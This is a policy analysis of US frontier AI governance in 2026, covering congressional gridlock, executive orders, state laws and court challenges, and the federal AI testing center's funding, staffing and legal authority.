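People who want a federal law disagree about preemption, or whether that law should override state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. In September, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, joined other safety and consumer organizations in telling Senate leaders not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The groups also wanted mandatory independent audits and standards set by the government. Republican leaders and the White House had been trying to override state AI laws since 2025.

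Without preemption of state laws, the June draft would have had fewer Democratic critics, but it would also have offered Republicans much less. The two versions of the FRONTIER Act provide a rough test of this. The July version limited state laws and had three Republican sponsors. The December version protects stronger state laws, and the act's Republican co-leader has not signed on to it. Other things changed between the two versions, including the election result, so preemption may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, the comparison suggests that dropping preemption mostly shifts opposition from Democrats to Republicans.

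Settling the dispute over state law might not have been enough. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would set up a federal testing program, and Lieu and Moran's would require a way to shut down powerful models. Both bills have bipartisan sponsors and neither is mainly about state law, but neither had reached the floor by mid-September.

### The president, the Speaker and the companies

In September, Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium on development would make the country lose its lead over China. Their opposition explains more of Congress's inaction in 2026 than the filibuster or the committees do. It accounts for the lack of action in the House, where a majority can act quickly, and for the bills that stalled after leaving committee.

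With a willing Speaker, some of those bills would probably have received votes, but it is less clear that the FRONTIER Act would have passed. Roll Call judged that no bill had a "critical mass of support". A majority of the House can force a vote over the Speaker's objections through a discharge petition, which takes 218 signatures, but only ten members signed the September letter. Many Republicans may have stayed quiet because Trump opposed a law, so support could have been higher under a different president.

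The Biden years show that a president's support is not enough to get a frontier AI law passed. Joe Biden wanted Congress to legislate on AI, but the Congress of 2023–24 passed no frontier AI law. This doesn't clear Trump of responsibility, because Republicans controlled the House then too and the dangers seemed more remote.

Trump's objection also seems to be partly about who has the power. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already has great power over AI companies. By December, a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as a formal version of what the administration already does.

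The July FRONTIER Act would have restricted the president's discretion. Its emergency procedure would have been the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could have sued over any restriction imposed for that reason outside the procedure. Presidents who want to keep their discretion have a reason to oppose such a bill even if they agree about the danger.

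Industry lobbying is harder to assess because the companies don't all want the same thing. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Yet industry groups opposed the June draft, and in October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

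Companies were therefore lobbying over the terms of a law as well as whether to have one. Without their lobbying, the bills would probably have been stricter, but Johnson would still have worried about China and Democrats would still have defended state laws. Lobbying may also have influenced Johnson's and Trump's views, and the public record isn't enough to fully separate its effect from theirs. For earlier technologies, industry support was the best predictor of which laws passed. AI companies' support depends heavily on a law's terms, as industry support for consumer privacy laws did.

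### Deadlock or decision?

A gridlock score would count AI as one unresolved issue, but in 2026 it involved both deadlock and a policy decision. Obernolte, Trahan, Cantwell and the senators with rival bills were deadlocked because they all wanted some federal law but could not agree on one. Johnson and Trump did not want Congress to restrict AI companies and used their positions to oppose restrictions, which would have been a policy decision under any voting rule.

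In the House, the decision probably mattered more, because leaders held back bills that members of both parties had already agreed on. The Senate looked closer to deadlock. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was writing an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but doubted in September that it would get "any traction". The gridlock interval describes the Senate's problem better than the House's, although Trump's opposition gave Republican senators another reason to hold back.

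### What the midterms change

Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts in the 2026 midterms, according to Associated Press figures in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Speaker Johnson will lose control of the House floor in January 2027, and Democrats will run the committees and have subpoena power, according to *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026). They can block any attempt to override state AI laws. All pending bills will expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

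Democrats will still be four votes short of ending a filibuster. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, nevertheless expects a law in the first few months of 2027 that is tougher than the July FRONTIER Act and requires testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Hashim thinks that the election defeat will make Republicans more willing to defy Trump, that AI companies will soften their opposition, and that Trump might sign. Hashim made this forecast the morning after the election, and it depends on several uncertain developments.

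Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps the veto. Overriding it would take more than 40 Republican votes across the two chambers, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far. A veto could therefore stop compulsory testing, licensing, new liability and a statutory power to block models, but not hearings or subpoenas.

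Democrats could make AI rules harder to veto by attaching them to a bill that Republicans also want. One precedent is the defense bill for fiscal year 2021, which included a law to coordinate federal AI research. It was the only bill that Congress passed over Trump's veto in his first term. But the AI law placed no real restrictions on companies, and Congress overrode the veto to save the defense bill.

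Congress could also avoid a veto by bargaining with Trump, and preemption would be an obvious thing for him to ask for. Hashim expects a 2027 law to include some preemption, but in a narrower form than in the July bill. Trump's administration would also implement any law he signed. If the SAFE AI Act became law in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028, four months before his term ends, and his Commerce Department would be writing the rules until then.

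## Who makes AI rules when Congress does not?

Since 2023, presidents and state legislatures have made most of the new AI rules in the United States. Presidents have used executive orders and agreements with companies. They can make these quickly, but their successors can drop them just as quickly. States have passed binding laws on frontier AI, but they lack the power to do much of what a federal law could, and the Trump administration has been trying to stop them since December 2025.

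### What an executive order can do

Executive orders direct federal officials, so their effect on everyone else is mostly indirect. A president can tell agencies what to study, which crimes to prosecute first and what terms to set when they buy software. In July 2025, for example, Trump told agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality", an order that companies can ignore if they don't sell to the government.

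Presidents can bind private companies directly only where the Constitution or a statute gives them the power. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down Harry Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills because neither authorized the seizure.

Trump's main AI order of 2026 shows how a president works around these limits. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals largely with AI-assisted hacking. Presidents can't create new crimes, so Trump told the attorney general to prioritize enforcing existing laws, such as those against computer intrusion and wire fraud. They can't appropriate money either, so he told the budget director to find out whether existing grant programs had funds available for AI tools that detect software flaws.

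A president cannot override state law just by signing an order. Under the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties prevail over conflicting state laws, and so do agency rules that Congress has authorized. A president who wants to block a state law must rely on one of these or persuade a court that the law is unconstitutional.

### The short life of a reporting rule

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, went further than any of Trump's AI orders because it placed a duty on AI developers. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over private industry for national defense, including the power to collect information from companies.

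Under the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to require reports from anyone developing a model with more than 10²⁶ operations of training. Developers would have to describe:

- their training plans and how they protected the training process
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and how they guarded them against theft
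- the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to get a model to do dangerous things such as help make a biological weapon

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was only 10²³ operations. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster running at that speed would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

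Biden's rule was easier to update than most statutes because the Secretary could redefine which models and clusters it covered "as needed on a regular basis", without going back to Congress or the president. But the rule only gave officials information. If a report had alarmed them, they would have needed some other legal power to stop the model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, had the job of writing the detailed regulation. The same bureau sent Anthropic its directive in June 2026. It published its proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), on September 11, 2024, 317 days after the order. The proposal would have amended the bureau's regulations on industrial surveys. Companies would have had to report every quarter, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New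 Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

The bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump took office, and the formal rule never took effect. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts that Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The order had lasted less than 15 months.

A final rule might have lasted longer, since an agency normally has to repeat the notice-and-comment process to repeal one. But the Congressional Review Act lets Congress overturn a recent rule by a simple majority in each chamber, with no filibuster, if the president signs. In early 2025, Congress could use the Act against rules issued after about the beginning of August 2024. Republicans had just won both chambers, so Biden's officials would have had to finish the rule within about nine months to protect it from the Act, and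 agencies often take longer than that.

The 10²⁶ threshold outlasted the rule itself. California used it in its 2025 law, and Trahan and Obernolte used it in the FRONTIER Act. It was probably an easy choice for later legislators because companies had been preparing to measure their training runs against it.

### Trump's orders and the companies' promises

Trump has signed several AI orders, but those in the table place no general duty on developers to test their models or report on them.

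| Date | Purpose of the order | Did it bind AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 (Biden) | Make developers report on very large training runs | Yes, until January 2025 |
| January 2025 | Remove barriers to AI development left by Biden's policies | No |
| July 2025 | Set standards for language models that agencies buy | Only if they sold to the government |
| December 2025 | Challenge state AI laws | No |
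| June 2026 | Arrange early government access to the most capable models | No |
| September 2026 | Replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" | No |

The June order came closest to regulating frontier AI. Officials were to design a classified test of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Trump included a clause stating that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval.

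A draft of Trump's AI executive order had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump was due to sign an earlier version on May 21 in front of technology executives but canceled the event. He told reporters that the country was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) stressed that the final version doesn't compel companies to share anything about their latest models.

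Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework and roughly kept to schedule. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that it was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Biden's Commerce Department had needed five times as long just to propose its reporting rule. A voluntary framework is quicker largely because officials can skip public notice and comment, but outsiders may then not learn what the companies agreed to. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit ethics group has sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

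The next agreement was public. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies promised:

1. Monitor models during training and use, including for dangerous biological, chemical and hacking abilities.
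2. Have an internal team check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. Hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this.

The accord's measures closely resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act, but a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called it morally binding. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump signed the terminology order the same day, and Compton (2026) describes it as separate from the accord in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

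The companies may have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. They want government contracts and export licenses, and the White House's SI Force has since given them a deadline for hiring auditors. If the administration is willing to use that leverage, the accord may constrain companies about as much as a weak statute would. But whoever is president decides when to use it. A company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly has no published standard to cite in court, and the public can't easily tell whether officials have excused a favored company.

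Competition law also limits what companies can promise each other, because competitors that agree to hold back a product risk an antitrust suit, whatever their motives. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could slow development together. As the headline indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt by the biggest companies to protect themselves from competitors. Congress could remove the antitrust risk with a statute, but a White House accord can't.

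The administration can also enforce laws that don't mention AI. In November 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases and serve as its main link to the SI Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Prosecutors can use computer crime laws against someone who hacks a hospital with an AI agent, but these laws are much less useful against a developer that has tested a dangerous model badly and hasn't yet caused any harm.

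### What the states require

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, by the White House's count. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that 38 states adopted or enacted about 100 measures that year. Many dealt with narrower subjects than frontier AI, such as deepfakes, chatbots and the government's own use of AI. For 2026, Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch* describes new privacy and AI laws in Connecticut and a Midwestern proposal that could become the country's strictest AI auditing rules.

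States can move faster than Congress for reasons Krehbiel's model would predict. Most state legislatures can pass an ordinary bill by a simple majority, and in most states one party controls both chambers and the governorship. But one-party control doesn't guarantee agreement. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill passed by his own party that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice and signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto.

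The table compares SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which copies much of its approach, and with Colorado's law on automated decisions.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Colorado, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers of such models with more than $500 million in revenue | Companies that make or use automated systems for decisions such as hiring and lending |
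| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | Tell people about the system, explain unfavorable decisions, offer human review |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general, up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Attorney general |

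California and New York let developers choose most of their own safety measures. A developer has to explain how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the state can penalize it if it doesn't do what it said. Neither state's officials can block a model's release. The fines are also small for these companies. A million-dollar fine is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which California's extra duties begin, so the law probably influences developers more through publicity than through penalties.

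Colorado's first law, passed in 2024, was more ambitious. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems that influence important decisions about people. Legislators postponed it in 2025 and replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. The new version relies more on informing people about automated decisions than on a duty to prevent discrimination.

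States can also act without an AI law. Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* explains that the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14, 2026. They used laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, alleging that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. These laws apply to every kind of business, so they are hard for the federal government to attack as AI regulation.

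### The campaign against state AI laws

After the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state AI laws, Trump tried to achieve part of what the ban would have done by executive order. Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (The White House, 2025), criticizes "50 discordant" state standards and directs several agencies to act against them.

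The Justice Department had 30 days to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026) reported that Attorney General Pam Bondi created it on January 9, 2026, one day before the deadline. The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11. The Federal Communications Commission would then consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state standards. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when state laws that require models to alter truthful answers conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

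The other tool was federal money, and TechInformed reported that states with laws on the Commerce Department's list would lose access to some of the government's $42.45 billion broadband program. This applied only to "non-deployment" funds, the money not needed for building networks, and only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Trump also told agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law might have to promise not to enforce it while receiving the money. But Congress decides the terms on which states receive federal money, so agencies can add conditions only where a statute lets them.

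Trump told his advisers to leave child safety laws and a few other subjects out of the bill they were drafting for Congress. This exemption doesn't apply to lawsuits, and the Justice Department has been free to pick its targets.

On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's AI company xAI had filed against Colorado over the state's original AI law. Proskauer thought this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law since the December order. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon accused Colorado of forcing companies to build "woke DEI ideology" into their products, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Among other arguments, the department objected to the law's exemption for AI systems that increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. It argued that the exemption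 allowed companies to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race, without the justification that the Constitution requires, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

That argument matches the December order, which objected to ideological bias in state laws and used Colorado's as its example. The order also objected that states sometimes regulate business beyond their borders, but Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* points out that the department's complaint didn't mention the law's effects on other states and that its press statement didn't mention the task force. The department's lawyers may have had good reason to leave out those effects. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions,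 although nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. A frontier AI law isn't unconstitutional just because it applies to out-of-state developers.

By July, Colorado had repealed the law at issue. The lawsuit may have sped up the repeal but was probably not the main cause. Legislators had postponed the law a year earlier, Jenner & Block described the state's own attorney general as already skeptical of it, and work on a replacement was well under way by April. The administration kept campaigning against the old law. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that a new federal proposal singled it out after its repeal.

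xAI's other cases have gone worse for the companies. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the ban violated freedom of speech, and the Justice Department supported it in court, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On September 4, 2026, the judge refused to suspend the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the main reason as xAI's delay, because the company had waited nearly three months after the law was signed before suing. The judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests strongly favored the state, Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports. He didn't discuss whether the free speech argument was likely to succeed, and xAI appealed the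 same day.

A district court in California refused to suspend a state law that requires AI companies to disclose what they used to train their models. xAI appealed that decision too. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes the state's defense of the law.

The two refusals keep the laws in force for now, but they don't establish that the laws are constitutional. The three cases also concern discrimination, sexual images and training data, so they offer little evidence of how a court would treat SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A requirement to publish safety information could raise its own free speech questions, and the December order mentions compelled disclosure as a possible First Amendment violation.

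Judges are aware that Congress's inaction could leave many of these questions to them. At a Federal Bar Association event, the chief judge of the Northern District of California asked whether lawmakers' "inability to pass laws" meant that courts would have "to figure out how we're going to do this", according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*. Courts can decide who pays for an injury or whether a statute is valid, but they can't set up a testing program, and they have to wait for someone to sue.

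### Can the states stand in for Congress?

In 1932 Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis described the states as laboratories that could try out policies without risk to the rest of the country. The record on AI gives this idea some support. California dropped a strict bill and came back with a lighter one. New York borrowed from the lighter one, Illinois passed its own transparency law, and people drafting federal bills could look at all three states' laws. Colorado's law proved unpopular with the businesses that would have to follow it, and the state replaced it within about two years, whereas Congress took 18 years to separate the nuclear regulator's conflicting duties.

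Colorado's experience provides limited evidence because the law never took effect. Legislators learned how companies and politicians reacted to it, but not whether it would have reduced discrimination. The effect of SB 53 is also hard to measure. The law aims to prevent rare catastrophes, and a few years could easily pass without one even if it did not work.

States can also set standards for the whole country, as observers expected SB 53 to do. This works especially well for transparency, since anyone in Ohio can read a safety framework that a developer publishes to satisfy California. It works less well for product restrictions, because a company that objects to Minnesota's ban may be able to turn off a feature only for users in Minnesota.

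Critics reply that companies will face a patchwork of conflicting rules, though it is still small in frontier AI. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company can satisfy both by meeting New York's deadline. Trump expressed particular concern for start-ups in his order, but the heaviest duties in both states apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The criticism is more convincing for AI used in hiring, lending and medicine, where many more companies are affected and states disagree more about what they want.

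The states' lack of expertise is probably a more serious weakness. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. New York is putting its AI office inside its financial regulator. Neither can easily match the NSA's knowledge of hacking, and the federal government may not share the results of its classified tests with them. If a developer's report plays down a model's abilities, state officials may have trouble noticing.

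States can't negotiate with China, control exports or direct the intelligence agencies. They also have little influence over a foreign developer that puts a model's weights online for anyone to download, although Congress would also find it difficult to influence such a developer.

These substitutes refute the simplest version of the gridlock argument, that nobody can make rules while Congress is deadlocked. Premise 2 is also too broad, because it refers to "US institutions" and several states have passed and revised AI laws within a couple of years. Gridlock in Congress even helps protect those laws from preemption. But premise 4, that governance would rely on executive action or fall short, fits the federal level, where a good deal of both has happened.

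Suppose in 2027 a developer refuses to allow outside testing of a model that officials think could help with a biological attack. The White House could remind the company of the accord, cancel its contracts or look for a way to use export controls. California's attorney general could seek a fine if the refusal broke the company's own published framework. But no official would have clear statutory power to require the test or to delay the model's release until it was done.

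## Does the federal government have the people, knowledge and legal authority to regulate AI?

If Congress gave an official the power to require AI tests, the official would still need money, testers, a detailed rule and a good chance of winning in court. These make up administrative capacity, the part of domestic policy capacity within agencies.

### From statute to enforcement

If Congress passed a law in March 2027 requiring developers to submit frontier models to a federal agency for testing before release, few of the steps that followed would be quick, though some could overlap.

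| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Get money through the normal budget | More than 15 months from first request to the start of the fiscal year |
| Hire a tester | About 100 days on average, plus about eight months for a top-secret clearance |
| Write a rule | One year to more than ten |
| Test one model | One to two weeks at METR |
| Defend the rule on appeal | About a year, longer if it reaches the Supreme Court |
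| Revise the rule | Usually the same procedure as writing it |

The budget figure comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), NIST's next task in mid-June 2026 was its budget request for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027. Congress can provide money sooner only by passing a separate bill or adding the money to one already under consideration.

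The testers would also need versions of each model with weaker safeguards or none. A released model usually refuses to help with a cyberattack, so testing it shows little about what a criminal could do after getting around the refusals. Developers now often lend government testers these less restricted versions, but they do so voluntarily. A law making testing compulsory would have to cover those versions and the computing power to run them.

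Rulemaking is probably the slowest step. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the 16 major rules it examined had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. Biden's officials took 317 days just to propose the AI reporting rule. Public comment does have a purpose. Winter and Bullock note that none of the AI companies covered by that proposal objected to reporting itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to what they would report and how often, and stressed that officials had to keep the information secure.

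Companies generally have six years to challenge a final rule in court. In *Corner Post* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the six years begin only when the rule first injures the company suing. A start-up founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a rule from 2028, unless Congress wrote a shorter limit into the AI law. Enforcing a rule may also require jury trials. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that people have a right to a jury when the securities regulator seeks to fine them for fraud. It is unclear whether that reasoning would cover fines for skipping an AI test.

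If the rule took four years, the average GAO found, it would be final in March 2031. If the length of task that AI systems can handle kept doubling every seven months, as in METR's trend, it would grow more than a hundredfold over those four years.

Congress can save time by writing the main duties into the statute, as California did, or by letting the agency issue a rule first and take comments afterward. But details in a statute are harder to change. Winter and Bullock's example is SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold by rule, but California's legislature would have needed a new bill.

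### The federal testing center

The government already has an office that tests frontier models. The Biden administration set it up within NIST in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and after Trump's terminology order it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

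According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center leads unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, looks for hidden "backdoors" in foreign models, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is an awkward role for an office that may one day have to recommend regulation at home.

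The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) depends on agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating its earlier ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Specialists from more than ten agencies advise the center through a joint task force.

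For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave the center about $10 million. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, raised that to about $15 million. IFP, a think tank that has costed the center's assignments, estimates that a suitable technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. On that budget, the center could employ at most 43 such people, with no money left for computing.

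IFP estimates that a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year, while one able to do everything the administration has assigned it would need $84 million. The larger figure is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. The estimates are based on interviews and on staffing at similar organizations, and they may understate computing costs, for which IFP allows only about $6 million of the $84 million. The administration asked Congress for $28.0 million for fiscal year 2027, enough for the minimal version. A bill to write the center into law cleared the House Science Committee in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), but procedural rules kept its sponsors from authorizing more than $20 million.

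The center's other problem in 2026 was its standing within the government. In April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director would fill in.

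Transformer also reports that the center's work seems to have had little influence on that summer's biggest decision, the government's use of export controls to take Anthropic's new model offline. The center's staff seem to have tested the model days earlier, but the decision came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. No law requires officials or companies to act on what the center finds.

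Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. Senator Budd, a Republican, raised the matter with two White House officials that month, according to a letter from his office (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that publication had stopped. That claim is a little too sweeping, because NIST has since listed new guidance on handling incidents during AI training, an item on a Chinese model released in August, and a draft on testing methods that is open for comment until February 2027. Public results on American companies' models, which an American regulator would need most, seem to be missing.

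By October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report in The Information. Supporters of closer ties hope they will bring the center more influence and money. Critics fear officials will soften its findings to suit the industry.

### The British comparison

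The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work in a country with far fewer frontier developers. The British figures here come from the institute and its parent department, DSIT (2026).

| | US center | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | About $15 million in fiscal year 2026, including the loan | £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third as many as the UK institute, according to Transformer | More than 100 technical staff |
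| Computing | Covered by its own small budget | Priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing |
| Testing | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by July 2026 |
| Power to require tests | None | None |

News reports disagree about the size of the funding gap. Transformer says the British institute gets almost six times as much, and the Associated Press says eight times. The figures differ mainly because the Associated Press left out the loan.

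The American center has not clearly done fewer tests than the UK institute, though the totals are hard to compare because one counts evaluations and the other counts models tested. The British tests seem to find more weaknesses. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several that the UK institute discovered and none from the American center. But companies choose what to put in these reports, and the center may have given them findings that it could not make public.

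Neither the British institute nor the US center can force a company to do anything, but people in power listen to the British institute. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. The US center had strong technical staff too, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. More money would let the center run better tests, but wouldn't by itself make the White House use the results.

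### The staff cuts of 2025

The center also relies on technical staff elsewhere in the government, and many of them left in 2025. The federal civilian workforce shrank by about a tenth that year, through dismissals, buyouts, retirements and a hiring freeze. An analysis in the journal *Science* found that more than 10,000 employees with doctorates in science and related fields left, about 14 percent of those employed at the end of 2024. Most of those who left quit or retired.

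In February 2025 the Trump administration began its staff cuts with employees on probation, who are the easiest to dismiss. This put recent recruits most at risk, including the AI specialists the Biden administration had hired over the previous year. In March the Trump administration closed 18F, a team of software experts who helped other agencies build and buy technology.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids, hospitals and other essential systems, lost about a third of its staff in 2025. IFP reports that the agency still did not have access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic released the model to selected organizations. The cuts may not have caused the delay, but they left fewer people to use the model once it arrived.

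The administration has tried to rebuild some of this expertise. In December 2025 it announced a Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, who would serve for two years. They could help agencies use AI, but checking a frontier developer's claims about biological weapons takes experience that few of them will have. The administration also proposed cutting funding for NIST's laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million in fiscal year 2027, while more than doubling the center's share.

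### Applying an old statute to AI

Without an AI law from Congress, an agency that wants to regulate AI has to find its authority in a statute written for something else. Two Supreme Court doctrines make this harder.

From 1984 to 2024, if a statute was unclear, judges had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court ended this rule, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges may still find an agency's reading persuasive, but they must now decide for themselves what the statute means.

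The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair" business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. If the FTC declared it unfair to release a frontier model without an outside safety test, its lawyers would have to convince a judge that this was the best reading of the law, whereas before 2024 they could have argued that it was one reasonable reading of a vague law. The judge would still give the FTC some leeway on facts, such as how much a model helps hackers, which is one reason for an agency to have good testers.

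Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to issue rules of great economic or political significance, and a plausible reading of broad language is not enough. In 2021 the Supreme Court blocked a pandemic eviction ban that health officials had based on a 1944 law about stopping the spread of disease, which mentioned measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it rejected a plan to use the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal.

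A requirement that every frontier model get FTC approval before release would probably fail this test, because the industry is worth trillions of dollars and the FTC has never licensed software. In *West Virginia*, the Court also counted Congress's rejection of similar programs against the agency. A judge could treat Congress's failed AI bills the same way, so gridlock could weaken the legal case for acting without Congress.

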